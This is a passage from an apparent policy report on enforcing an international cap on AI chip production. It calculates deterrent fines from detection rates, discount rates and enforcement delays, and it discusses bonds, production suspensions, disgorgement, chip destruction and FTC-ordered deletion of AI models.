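For the plant with a $2 billion yearly gain, if λ is 0.25, F is $4 billion and r is 0.1, cheating is worth about $2.9 billion. A 50% larger fine would reduce this to $1.4 billion, while a 50% higher detection rate would reduce it to $1.1 billion. Doubling either one would reduce it to zero, so faster detection has no advantage over a larger fine at the point where cheating stops being profitable. This advantage matters for offenders who still expect to profit and are deciding how much to produce.

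Davis's result does not apply to a seller who has already received the money. Doubling the fine doubles that seller's expected cost. With an L of three years and an H of five, doubling the detection rate λ from 0.5 to 1 raises the expected cost by only 14%, because inspectors would have caught most sellers in time anyway. Doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises it by 64%. Faster detection therefore has diminishing returns for a regulator who relies on fines after the sale.

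By the same calculation, saving a year after discovery lowers the required fine almost as much as saving a year before it. In the $34,100 example, cutting the average detection lag from two years to one lowers the fine to $29,800. Cutting the enforcement lag from three years to two lowers it to $30,800 and needs no extra inspections.

These comparisons understate the value of inspecting plants, because inspectors who find the chips before the sale prevent the gain. A regulator also can't raise fines without limit, because firms can pay only so much. Inspections and fines reinforce each other. With an r of 0.1, each extra $1,000 of fine adds about $590 to the seller's expected cost at a λ of 0.5, but only about $230 at a λ of 0.1.

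Informants might reduce the required fine considerably. In the model of Allain and colleagues, letting a cartel member report the others without paying a fine lowers the minimum deterrent fine from 6.67 to 5.67 times the yearly extra profit. According to *Optimal Fines in the Era of Whistleblowers*, paying informants lowers the minimum fine much more, to less than a tenth of the amount Becker's approach requires.

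Such a large reduction is unlikely for chips. Members of a cartel are separate firms, and each has to worry that another will report first. A single chipmaker would have to worry about its own employees and suppliers, who may have less to gain from reporting and more to lose. But if a state or firm had to build a whole covert supply chain, many more people would be involved, and Scher and Thiergart think international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect such a supply chain.

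### Which discount rate to use

A firm's discount rate affects the fine about as much as the detection rate does, and there is good evidence on the rates firms use. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) collected the rates that managers mentioned in conference calls with investors between 2002 and 2021. On average, firms required a return of 15.7% a year from new projects and estimated their cost of capital at 8.4%. The software company Intuit, for instance, put its cost of capital at 9 to 9.5% in 2014 and required a return of 15%.

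The higher average overstates how impatient firms are, because many firms leave head-office costs out of their project calculations and raise the required return to compensate. Gormsen and Huber's *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025) puts the average gap between the discount rate and the cost of capital at only 3 percentage points, which suggests a discount rate of 11 or 12%.

The formulas here use continuous compounding, so 8.4% a year corresponds to an r of 0.08, 11.5% to 0.11 and 15.7% to 0.15. An r of 0.1 is reasonable for a large listed firm. A lower r may suit a future fine better, since a fine resembles a debt more than an investment. But the required fine rises with r, so 0.15 is the safer choice. It raises the fine in the main example from $34,100 to $42,400.

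Gormsen and Huber find that most firms change their discount rates less than once every five years, so a rate written into an agreement might stay accurate much longer than an estimate of chip depreciation would.

The data come from large listed companies, and a covert chipmaker could be different. The gap between discount rate and cost of capital is wider for firms with financial constraints or little competition. The managers who approve the scheme may also expect to leave before the firm is fined. If they decide alone, the firm could behave as if r were 0.3 or more, even if its shareholders are patient. The fine would then have to be about $80,000 a chip.

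No comparable measurement exists for governments. A penalty five years away may hardly influence leaders who expect to lose office, or who expect the next two years to decide a military contest. Their r could then be high, even though governments can usually borrow at lower rates than companies. With an r of 0.5 and a λ of 0.5, the formula gives a penalty of nine times the gain.

Members of an agreement may also discount the future at different rates. Akpalu's *A Dynamic Model of Mesh Size Regulatory Compliance* allows for a similar difference between a fishing community and society as a whole. If members' rates differ, a single penalty formula would deter some of them much less than others.

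### Detection rates that vary

The formula uses one constant λ, but the detection rate could change with the age of the violation. Abusin and colleagues allow for this by writing the rate as the product of two terms. One depends on how often the offender cheats, how hard the offender tries to hide it and how much effort enforcers make. The other can rise, fall or stay constant over time. They do not measure the size of these effects.

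For chips, λ might well fall over time. Inspectors could have a good chance of noticing a mismatch in memory deliveries during the first year, but much less chance once the chips have spread across many data centres. If λ is 1 in the first year and 0.1 afterwards, the average lag is 4.3 years. A constant λ with the same average lag would require a fine of $47,700, but the correct fine is $38,700 because most discoveries come early. If λ instead started low and rose later, the fine based on a constant λ could be too low. The average lag alone is therefore not enough to set the fine accurately.

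The detection rate also depends on the size of the operation. Koopmanschap and Barten find that smaller hidden facilities give weaker signs of their presence, so a small batch at a small site may be much harder to discover than a large one. If λ is 0.5 for 100,000 chips but 0.1 for 10,000, deterring the smaller batch takes a fine of $85,400 a chip, compared with $34,100 for the larger one. Courts usually treat smaller offences more leniently, but under a cap, a lower fine per chip for small violations would encourage cheats to split production into small hidden batches.

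The condition also assumes that inspectors eventually find every violation and that every discovery within the horizon leads to a paid fine. Let q be the share of violations that inspectors can ever find and R the share of timely discoveries that lead to a paid fine. The required fine is then 1/(q × R) times as large. The previous section compared inspectors who find every violation at a λ of 0.5 with inspectors who find 70% of violations at a λ of 1. With an R of 1, the first system requires a fine of $34,100 and the second $42,600, despite its quicker discoveries.

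The model that Abusin and colleagues attribute to Davis already includes R, which may be low for fishers. Abusin surveyed fishers at a reservoir near Khartoum in 2010, and about 75% of them believed that a violator could avoid paying the fine. If the United States and China could each veto their own punishment under the draft treaty, R might be so close to zero for them that no realistic penalty could deter them.

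### What the cheater believes

Whether a penalty deters a cheater depends on the detection rate the cheater expects. If the true λ is 0.5 but a firm believes it is 0.1, a fine of $34,100 will not deter that firm, though it would deter one that knew the true rate. Inspectors could correct such beliefs by publishing how often they find discrepancies planted in test records, if the results are good.

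Whoever sets the fine will also be uncertain about λ, and using an average value would make the fine too low. If they think λ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1, the average, 0.55, gives a fine of $33,200. But the expected cost of a fine falls steeply when λ is low, so deterring a cheater with the same uncertainty would take a fine of $44,200. Deterring a cheater who knows the scheme is well hidden, and that λ is therefore 0.1, would take $85,400. Cheaters probably know more than inspectors about how well they have hidden their chips, so the lower values of λ deserve extra weight.

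Abusin's survey is a rare test of whether such beliefs affect behaviour, but its results are weak. Of the 241 fishers in the analysis, 88% had used illegal nets in the past year. Those who thought the chance of getting caught had fallen did not violate significantly more than the others, but 96% of the sample thought so, which left only about ten people for comparison. Fishers who bought their nets on credit, which Abusin took as a sign of a high discount rate, violated somewhat more often, but the difference was only marginally significant. The difference could also reflect poverty, since many fishers had no other income. These findings give little guidance on how a semiconductor company with lawyers and financial planners would behave.

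*Dynamic Law Enforcement with Learning* (Garoupa and Jellal, 2004) models an enforcement agency whose costs fall as it catches more offenders. It may then be best to start with fines below the maximum, often combined with more detection, because lower fines allow a few more offences for the agency to learn from. This would be dangerous under a chip cap, where a single large violation might be catastrophic. Inspectors could get much of the same experience from discrepancies planted for them to find, without any real undeclared chips.

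### Attitudes to risk

All these figures assume that the cheater is risk-neutral. A risk-averse firm would give a small chance of a ruinous fine more weight than the expected fine implies, so a somewhat smaller fine might deter it. Allain and colleagues cite work by Boyer and Dionne showing that such firms respond more to a larger fine than to an equivalent increase in detection. This seems to contradict Davis, probably because Boyer and Dionne compare changes with the same effect on the expected fine, while in Davis's model faster detection also ends the offender's income sooner.

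Many researchers believe that criminals respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, which in standard models implies that criminals like risk. *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences* offers another explanation, in which offenders who discount the future can respond this way even if they dislike risk. So even if inspections deterred chipmakers better than fines, that would not prove that the chipmakers like risk.

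The risk-neutral formula would set the penalty too low for cheats who are willing to take a bad bet. A firm close to bankruptcy has little left to lose from a large fine, and a government that believes it is losing a military race may gamble if success would reverse its position.

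## Deciding when the penalty falls

A three-year enforcement lag multiplies the required fine by 1.35 for a cheater with a discount rate of 0.1, and by almost 2.5 for one with a rate of 0.3. An enforcer can respond by finishing cases sooner or by designing the penalty so the cheater gains nothing from delay.

### From discovery to payment

Inspectors who discover undeclared chips have to work out which firm made them, then prove how many it made and when. An authority then decides on the penalty, and the firm may appeal before it has to pay. A three-year lag might consist of six months for attribution, a year for proof, three months for the decision, a year for the appeal and three months for payment.

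If r is 0.1, shortening any stage by a month lowers the required fine by just under 1%, so the enforcer can start with the stage that is easiest to shorten, which may be the appeal. If the firm had to pay after the first decision, and got its money back with interest if it later won, the appeal would no longer add to the lag and the judges could take as long as they needed.

Proof is harder to speed up, especially if it includes what the managers knew. A court could spend years on a claim such as TSMC's that it did not know where its dies were going. An agreement could instead make a plant liable for any missing chips it can't account for within, say, 60 days, whatever its managers knew or intended. The plant would then be liable for honest counting errors unless the rule allowed some tolerance, which cheaters could use. At a plant making a million chips a year, a tolerance of 0.1% would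 let 1,000 disappear each year without a penalty.

A firm that confesses spares the enforcer most of this work. In March 2025 a US Commerce Department official encouraged exporters to report even old violations, saying penalties are often "way, way lower" for those who do, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Had Discussions About Increasing Statute of Limitations for Export Violations* (2025). Under a chip cap, the discount couldn't be that generous, because a seller who could confess and keep most of the $2 billion would have good reason to cheat first and confess afterwards. A seller who confesses should at least have to hand over the whole gain, with interest.

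Firms can also cause delays themselves. For a firm with an r of 0.1 that faces a $3.4 billion fine, postponing payment by a year is worth about $325 million, probably far more than its lawyers would cost.

### Interest from the date of the violation

Suppose the fine grows at a yearly interest rate i from the day of the violation until the firm pays. The firm discounts the fine at r, so each year of delay lowers its present value at a rate of only r − i. If the two rates are equal they cancel, and the condition for deterrence becomes

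F ≥ G / (1 − e^(−λH)),

where F is the fine before interest and G is the gain. The term 1 − e^(−λH) is the chance that inspectors find the violation within the enforcement horizon, H. With an H of five years, F has to be 1.09 times the gain at a detection rate (λ) of 0.5, and 2.54 times at 0.1. The enforcement lag has dropped out, so whoever sets the fine doesn't need to predict how long a case will take. This result is the report's own, as are the worked figures that follow.

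Interest that starts only at discovery is less effective, because the cheater still benefits from the years before it. The table shows the required fine per chip for the seller who gains $20,000 on each, with r = 0.1, L = 3 years and H = 5 years.

| Interest at 10% runs from | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No interest | $34,100 | $85,400 |
| Discovery | $25,300 | $63,300 |
| The violation | $21,800 | $50,800 |

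The firm doesn't necessarily pay less in the end. If inspectors find the chips after two years and the firm pays three years later, a fine of $21,800 will have grown to $35,900. If they take five years to find the chips, it will have grown to $48,500.

A legal maximum could stop a fine from growing with interest. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, can impose an administrative fine of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. For a bulk sale of chips at $30,000 each, the limit would be $60,000 a chip. A fine of $50,800 growing at 10% a year would pass that limit in under two years, before a three-year case ended. A maximum in a chip agreement should therefore apply to the fine before interest.

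Calculating interest also requires a starting date for each chip. If a plant has produced chips covertly for years and kept no accurate records, the agreement could presume the earliest date that fits the evidence and let the plant's operator prove a later one.

Charging interest on the fine doesn't work against a cheater whose discount rate is well above the interest rate. For a firm with an r of 0.3, a fine that grows at 10% still loses value quickly. At a λ of 0.5, the fine before interest would have to be $52,600 a chip to deter this firm. A fine of $21,800 would cost the firm only about $8,300 in expectation, less than half of the gain from cheating.

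Raising the interest rate to 0.3 would solve this in theory, but a firm that paid after five years would then owe $97,700 a chip, more than three times the sale price, and might go bankrupt. A shorter enforcement lag is more useful against impatient firms. Without interest, the fine needed to deter this firm falls from $80,200 to $44,000 when L is cut from three years to one.

A rate of 15% seems a sensible compromise. Gormsen and Huber's data suggest that large firms discount at 11 or 12%, so most of them would lose money by prolonging a case.

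### Bonds posted in advance

Interest does not help if the firm has no money left when the fine is due. An agreement could require each chip plant to post a bond before it starts production and to forfeit the bond if it cheats. The bond would have to stay in place until H years after the plant's last production, because inspectors could still discover a violation until then.

The size of the bond depends on whether the plant forfeits the interest as well as the deposit. If the holder pays the interest out to the plant every year, a late forfeiture costs the plant only the original sum, and the bond has to be $34,100 per chip at a λ of 0.5, the same as a fine without interest. If the interest stays in the account and is forfeited too, $21,800 is enough if the account earns 10%. A safe account would probably earn less, and at 4% the bond has to be $28,600.

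The enforcer also has to guess how many chips a plant might make in secret. A bond covering 100,000 chips at $28,600 each would be about $2.9 billion. A firm that discounts at 10% and earns 4% on the account loses the difference, or roughly $170 million a year. For a plant making a million declared chips a year, that is $170 a chip, which is small next to a $30,000 price. A newcomer making 20,000 chips a year could hardly afford the same bond, so the amount would have to depend on how much the plant can produce.

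Impatience weakens a bond's deterrent effect, even though the firm pays the deposit up front. The firm pays it whether or not it cheats, so cheating risks only the refund, and an impatient firm puts little value on a refund that is years away. With an r of 0.3 and an account earning 4%, losing a dollar of the bond in five years matters to the firm only as much as losing 27 cents today. The main advantage of a bond is that the money will certainly be there to collect.

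A bank in a third country that follows published instructions and has no claim on the money would be a better holder for the bond than the plant's own government or the inspecting body. The government might return the money to a national champion whatever the inspectors found. The inspecting body would have a financial reason to find violations if it could keep forfeited deposits.

Forfeiture can wait until the appeal finishes. The plant can't spend the deposit in the meantime, so the enforcer loses little by waiting if the interest stays in the account. The rule for handling disagreement among members matters more than the timing. If forfeiture required consensus, as proactive decisions do in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a government could protect its own firm by refusing to agree. If refunds required consensus instead, any government could keep an innocent foreign firm's money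 locked up indefinitely. An independent panel that had to rule by a fixed date would avoid both outcomes, if the members were willing to create one.

A bond is less promising for a state that wants a military capability, because the state might be willing to forfeit even a very large deposit. Deductions from its future production quota would at least leave it with fewer chips.

### Suspending production on strong suspicion

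An enforcer can act before proving a violation by suspending a plant's right to produce while the investigation continues. For a large plant, this would be a severe penalty. Suppose a plant produces a million declared chips a year, and the plant and its customers together make $20,000 on each. Every month of lost production would cost them about $1.7 billion. A two-month suspension would cost about as much as the $3.4 billion fine for 100,000 covert chips, and the losses would begin immediately.

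Suspending production costs just as much if the plant is innocent. Suppose that 2% of plants cheat in a given year, and that the chip count shows a mismatch at 90% of them and, through honest error, at 5% of the other plants. Only 27% of the plants with a mismatch would then be cheating. If inspectors suspended production only when a second check of the same quality, such as a comparison with memory deliveries, also showed a mismatch, the share would rise to 87%. That figure assumes that the errors in the two checks are independent.

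A milder measure, similar to the US hold on Super Micro's shipments, is to stop deliveries but let the plant keep working, while inspectors guard the finished chips. During a three-month hold, the plant would make 250,000 chips, which would wait six weeks on average. With a depreciation rate (δ) of 0.2 and an r of 0.1, the wait would cost about $1,100 a chip, or $275 million. Stopping production for the same three months would cost $5 billion if the plant permanently lost that part of its quota.

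Members can use these figures to decide how much suspicion justifies a hold or a full stop. When 27% of suspected plants are guilty, there are about 2.7 innocent plants for each guilty one. A hold is then worthwhile if the members value keeping a violator from shipping for three months at $750 million or more. For a full stop, the threshold is almost $14 billion. Members who fear a catastrophe would probably accept a hold after one mismatch. Requiring two mismatches for a full stop seems reasonable.

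An innocent plant's losses would be much smaller if it could make up the missed production later. A plant under a binding cap may well have the spare capacity. The agreement could also end any suspension automatically after three months unless investigators produced new evidence, since they might otherwise feel no urgency to finish. Inspectors should secure the plant's records before they announce a suspension, because it warns the managers that they are under suspicion.

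BIS can also bar a violator from taking part in exports. A long ban resembles a prison sentence more than a fine, because the loss comes year by year. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, analyse how discounting weakens long sentences. If prison is equally unpleasant each year and an offender discounts at 10%, doubling a five-year sentence raises its discounted severity by only 62%. At a discount rate of 25%, extending a ten-year sentence by a fifth raises the expected discounted severity by 4%, while raising the chance of imprisonment by a fifth raises it by 20%.

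The same reasoning supports short, early bans on production. If a firm has an r of 0.1 and a steady yearly profit, a ban that starts in five years must last about 20 months to cost it as much as a one-year ban that starts now. If its r is 0.3, even a permanent ban that starts in five years costs it less than a one-year ban that starts now.

### How long a violation should stay punishable

US law offers two examples of an enforcement horizon. In April 2024, Congress doubled the time limit for civil and criminal cases under the main sanctions laws from five years to ten, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The limit stayed at five years for most export-control violations, which are closer to what a chip cap would prohibit. In April 2026, Congressman Ryan Mackenzie introduced a bill to extend that limit to ten years as well (Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie, *Mackenzie,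 Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). A House committee approved it 44–0 two weeks later (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). In June, Mackenzie proposed adding the same limit to a larger bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The limit remains five years unless Congress enacts one of these proposals.

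Under Mackenzie's text, the authorities must start a case within ten years of the violation, and issuing a charging letter counts as starting a civil one. H, as defined here, is instead a deadline for discovery. If attribution and proof take a year and a half, a five-year limit on charges leaves only three and a half years for discovery. At a λ of 0.1, without interest, the shorter discovery period raises the required fine from $85,400 to $107,300 a chip. A ten-year limit on charges would lower it to $66,100.

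If the fine accrues interest at the cheater's own discount rate, its size depends only on the horizon and the detection rate. The table gives the fine before interest as a multiple of the gain.

| λ | H = 5 years | H = 10 years | H = 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.54 | 1.58 | 1.16 |
| 0.15 | 1.90 | 1.29 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extending the horizon H lowers the required fine more when there is interest, because a fine in year nine then deters as much as one in year one. At a λ of 0.1, extending H from five years to ten lowers the required fine by 27% without interest and by 38% with it.

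Ten years seems a reasonable minimum for a chip cap, and 20 would be better if detection is as slow as it has been for smuggling.

A longer time limit for imposing penalties is useful only if the evidence survives. After Congress lengthened the limit for sanctions cases, the US Treasury also extended its record-keeping requirements for certain transactions, according to Diaz Trade Law. A chip agreement would need a similar extension for records of wafer counts, memory deliveries and serial numbers. Honest managers would need these records too, since they may have no other defence against an accusation about events 15 years earlier.

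### Whether people respond to swift punishment

All these calculations treat delay as discounting, but it is uncertain whether people respond to it that way. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, surveyed scholars who study crime and found that 48% believed swiftness plays a major role in deterrence. More than half said they knew of no evidence on its effect or that the evidence was scarce.

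*Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2020) reports a controlled experiment that tested the question directly. At a Harvard laboratory, 296 people played a game in which they guessed which of 32 cards a computer had drawn. A correct guess earned 10 points and a wrong one 4. In four of the 28 rounds, players could cheat by looking at the card, which guaranteed the 10 points but reduced a possible donation to charity. Cheaters had a 25% chance of being caught, and those who were caught lost 10 points and had to sit out a round.

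The researchers varied when players learned whether they had been caught, and when the penalty followed.

| When players learned the result | When the penalty followed | Share of opportunities used to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Same round | Next round | 38.2% |
| Same round | Two rounds later than that | 53.2% |
| Two rounds later | The round after the result | 50.4% |
| Two rounds later | Two further rounds later | 37.5% |

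The fastest and slowest punishments deterred cheating about equally, and both deterred it better than the two intermediate schedules. Standard discounting can't explain this, because it predicts the most cheating under the longest delay. Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that players dreaded a long period of uncertainty, but dread alone would make deterrence rise steadily with delay, and it didn't. The differences from the third schedule were only marginally significant, so the pattern needs replication before it is used to design penalties.

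The experiment also has limited relevance to a five-year wait. Each session took about 45 minutes, and players received all their money at the end, so a delayed fine cost them the same as an immediate one. Cheating also earned more on average than honest play under every schedule, about 6.5 points a round against 4.2. Under Becker's rule, everyone would therefore cheat, and the experiment measured what held back the people who didn't.

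*Dreading delayed punishment* (Jaynes and Wilson, 2022) also found evidence of this dread when it asked young adults about hypothetical sanctions. Respondents strongly preferred immediate punishment to delayed punishment, which suggests that waiting makes it worse. But the preference was weaker for financial sanctions, the kind a chipmaker would most likely face.

Dušek and Traxler studied real speeding fines from cameras near Prague. An administrative backlog delayed some tickets by up to three months, and later the researchers randomly assigned tickets to quick or slow processing. After receiving a ticket, drivers were 34 to 44% less likely to speed, and this effect was no smaller when the ticket came late. But when a ticket took four weeks or more to go out, the share of fines paid on time fell by 7 to 9%. Dušek and Traxler's preferred explanation is that drivers take a slow ticket as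 a sign that the authority is also slow to pursue unpaid fines. A chipmaker might draw a similar conclusion from a slow investigation and decide to fight the fine.

The study measured how drivers behaved after punishment, so it can't show whether the prospect of a late ticket would have deterred a first offence. Quick tickets did make drivers slow down sooner, a benefit that would also apply to a plant still making undeclared chips.

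Much of the enthusiasm for swift punishment comes from HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii that jailed people for a few days after each detected violation. Early results were very good, but Dušek and Traxler point out that the programme changed the certainty and severity of punishment as well as its speed, and that later trials elsewhere failed to reproduce the results.

Economists have also studied present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Friehe and Miceli (2023), in *Celerity of punishment and deterrence*, apply it to the speed of punishment. Friehe and Mungan (2024), in *Inmate Assistance Programs*, set out a simple version of such a model, in which a person values a choice at

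today's payoff + β × all future payoffs,

where β is less than 1. They leave out ordinary discounting, so a fine next month and a fine in five years weigh the same. If the gain comes today and β is 0.7, the fine has to be 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as large as for someone without the bias. Cutting the enforcement lag from three years to two would make no difference to this person, because either way the fine lies in the future.

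Present bias probably matters less for covert chip production than for most crimes. *Present Bias and Criminal Law* notes that people with this bias may give in to an immediate temptation but would not plan to exploit a more distant one. A firm has to plan covert production months before it sells a chip. At that point the gain and the fine are both in the future, so β reduces them equally and the bias does not affect the decision. It could still affect a manager who already has undeclared chips in a warehouse and a buyer offering cash.

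For a large firm, ordinary discounting is probably a better guide than the results on individuals, because large firms routinely compare future sums at a stated rate. The results on individuals may apply to the firm's managers, who can dread an investigation even if a company can't. Even a short prison sentence could also deter managers. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that much of the harm to white-collar offenders comes from going to prison at all, which favours short sentences with a high chance of conviction.

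The prospect of a penalty may also hurt a listed company long before any ruling, because lenders and customers can react within days of an investigation becoming public. This harm would deter firms even if the fine came late, although it would fall on innocent companies too.

None of these studies tested governments. Interest on a late penalty would hardly matter to a leader who expects to lose office soon. To influence that leader, the penalty would have to begin while the people who ordered the violation were still in power.

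## Deciding whether penalties take back profits or capability

Even a prompt penalty does little to deter cheating if it takes away something the cheater doesn't value. A state that made 100,000 undeclared chips for a weapons programme may never have sold any, so an order to hand over its profits would cost it nothing. Whoever sets the penalties has to choose whether to base them on the cheater's profit, the harm to others, or the AI capability the chips produced.

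### What disgorgement leaves the seller

Disgorgement is the simplest penalty based on profit, but on its own it can't deter a seller who may escape or pay late. The table shows what the seller in the running example can expect if disgorgement is the only penalty. It uses the same discount rate (r = 0.1), enforcement lag (L = 3 years) and enforcement horizon (H = 5 years) as the main fine calculation.

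| Detection rate (λ) | Expected cost of disgorgement | Expected profit left | Multiplier that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.47 billion | $1.53 billion | 4.3 |
| 0.15 | $0.63 billion | $1.37 billion | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | $1.17 billion | $0.83 billion | 1.7 |
| 1 | $1.34 billion | $0.66 billion | 1.5 |

Cheating is profitable in every row. Even if discovery takes only a year on average, the seller expects to keep a third of the gain, mainly because it pays the fine three years after discovery. The multiplier in the last column is the required fine divided by the gain. At a λ of 0.5, for example, it is $3.4 billion divided by $2 billion.

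Charging interest from the date of sale, at the seller's own discount rate, has part of the same effect. The seller then expects to keep 8% of the gain at a λ of 0.5 and 61% at a λ of 0.1, because some discoveries still come too late for punishment.

A firm deciding whether to cheat considers its chance of escape, and a published multiplier lets it consider the larger penalty too. This answers the possible complaint that a multiplier makes a firm pay for violations nobody discovered.

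### Mistakes about the gain

A multiplier can't correct a wrong estimate of the gain. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1994) argues that such errors make penalties based on gain risky, and that penalties based on harm are generally better. Suppose someone stands to gain $1,000 from a harmful act and the court estimates the gain at $950. A penalty equal to the estimate leaves a profit of $50, so they go ahead whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty equal to the estimated harm would probably have stopped them even if the court had misjudged the harm badly, because almost any estimate would have been above $1,000.

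They illustrate this with a million people who each have the chance to do something harmful. The gain and the harm each vary from $1 to $100, and the court can be wrong by up to $1 about either. These errors reduce the net benefit to society by 32% if penalties equal the gain and by less than 1% if penalties equal the harm. When the court can be wrong by up to $25 about the harm, the loss from harm-based penalties is still only 4%.

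In this example, offenders know in advance which way the court will err. Polinsky and Shavell find that unbiased mistakes about the gain do not weaken deterrence if offenders don't know the direction of the error in advance and the rule punishes every violation regardless of its benefits, as a chip cap presumably would. But a chip seller probably would know, since it keeps the accounts. If it persuades the panel that sets the fine that each chip cost $14,000 to make, rather than the actual $10,000, the panel will put the gain at $16,000 a chip instead of $20,000. Even with the right multiplier, the seller then expects to keep $4,000 a chip, or $400 million on the batch.

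Polinsky and Shavell suggest a modified penalty, equal to the gain plus enough extra to deter even if the court underestimates the gain. How much extra is needed depends on how accurate the estimates are. Suppose the panel's estimates have a standard deviation of 20% around the true gain, and sellers can predict them. With nothing added, half the sellers expect to profit. Raising every fine by half deters about 95% of all sellers. In the main example, the fine rises from $34,100 to about $51,000 a chip.

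Applying the multiplier of 1.7 to the full $30,000 sale price gives the same $51,000, and the panel then needs no evidence about costs. US racketeering law has a similar shortcut, which allows a fine of up to twice the offender's "gross profits or other proceeds", as Polinsky and Shavell note.

### When nobody can price the harm

Polinsky and Shavell's case for harm-based penalties requires the court to estimate harm reasonably well. If offenders can predict the court's mistakes about both gain and harm, Polinsky and Shavell can prove that harm-based penalties are better than gain-based ones only when the largest possible mistake about harm is small enough.

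The harm from undeclared chips is mainly a small increase in the risk of a catastrophe, and reasonable people could disagree about the size of that increase by a factor of a thousand. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and that the 100,000 chips raise its probability by between one in a million and one in a thousand. The expected harm is then between $100 million and $100 billion. A penalty equal to the lower figure wouldn't deter a seller who gains $2 billion, and few chipmakers could pay the higher one.

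Part of the argument still holds, because the members of an agreement don't need to put an exact price on the harm. They only have to agree that it is greater than the gain, which is true in this example if the chips raise the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 50,000. They can then set the fine at the gain, which they know how to calculate, plus a margin. This would also avoid a dispute in every case about how dangerous AI is, which governments may never agree on.

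The violation itself has to trigger the penalty, whether or not harm follows. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an act that brings a gain of $100 and has an even chance of causing $500 of harm. If the offender gives up the gain only when harm occurs, the expected penalty is $50 and the act is worth doing. A penalty equal to the harm would cost the offender $250 on average and deter the act. Under a chip cap, even a harm-based penalty would fail if it were imposed only after a catastrophe, since there might be nobody left to collect it.

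Polinsky and Shavell also object that a gain-based penalty on every violation would deter acts whose benefits exceed their harm. This objection matters less for a chip cap, because the parties to it presumably want to prevent all covert production, including any that would turn out harmless.

### Why profit is the wrong measure for a user or a state

A firm that trains AI models on its own covert chips may have no profit to hand over when inspectors arrive. Suppose it has spent more than $1 billion and run 100,000 H100-equivalents for six months without selling anything. Its accounts show a loss, but at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could have done more than 1,500 times as many operations as their draft treaty allows for a single training run.

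The enforcer could instead charge the firm for the computing power it used, which avoids having to estimate what the model is worth. At $2.35 an hour, the H100 contract price in March 2026, renting 100,000 chips for a year would cost about $2.1 billion. The enforcer should use the market rent under the cap, which could be much higher, and could then apply a multiplier, as with a seller. But a model that puts the firm ahead of all its competitors could be worth many times what it cost to train, so even this charge may not deter the firm.

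After a seizure, the firm still has the trained model, any data it generated and the knowledge of which methods worked. A state keeps all of these too, and may already have used them to design a weapon. Taking back any of this requires other remedies. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council can respond to a member's violation by requiring more monitoring or restrictions on AI activities, making the violator give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending that other members take stronger protective actions. The treaty's list of responses doesn't include deleting models or giving other members extra computing power.

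### Seizing and destroying chips

Seizure stops the chips from producing anything more, and it is the easiest of these remedies to check. Under the draft treaty, a chip counts as functional until the technical body certifies its destruction. Inspectors supervise the destruction and record it in a certificate, and nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission. A violator therefore couldn't report chips as scrap and keep using them.

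Destroying chips that still work is wasteful, but it removes the extra computing power that the cap was meant to prevent and gives inspectors no financial reason to find violations. An enforcer could instead sell the chips to declared data centres and use the money to compensate buyers who had paid the full price in good faith. The members would then have to subtract 100,000 chips from the next year's production to offset the extra computing power.

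The draft treaty also mentions mechanisms that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. These could be useful against a member that misuses declared chips, but would be less useful against covert production because the manufacturer could leave them out.

### Deleting models

The nearest legal precedent for taking back what the chips produced comes from US privacy cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete AI models they developed with data they had no right to use. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), explained that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm it develops with it.

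Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the remedy to the Cambridge Analytica case, but Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, is the clearer example. According to the FTC, between 2017 and 2019 the company combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop facial recognition technology, which it also sold to business customers. Under the January 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, the facial data it had extracted without consent and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The announced terms did not make it hand over what the business customers had paid, so it lost the capability but kept the profit, whereas ordinary disgorgement takes the profit and leaves the capability.

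In March 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a complaint that its weight-loss app, Kurbo, had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. The FTC announced that the company would pay $1.5 million as well as delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC had not accused the company of training algorithms on the data, and that nobody had identified one to destroy. The case shows that the FTC can obtain such an order, but gives no evidence on how well deletion works.

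In the most recent case, the dating site OkCupid gave Clarifai, a facial recognition company, access to nearly three million users' photos in 2014. The FTC alleged that OkCupid and its affiliate Match tried to conceal this for years. Their settlement in March 2026 included no payment and no order to delete anything. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, deleted the photos and the models trained on them anyway, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Clarifai didn't disclose how long it had used the models, but after 12 years they were probably obsolete, so it would have lost little by deleting them.

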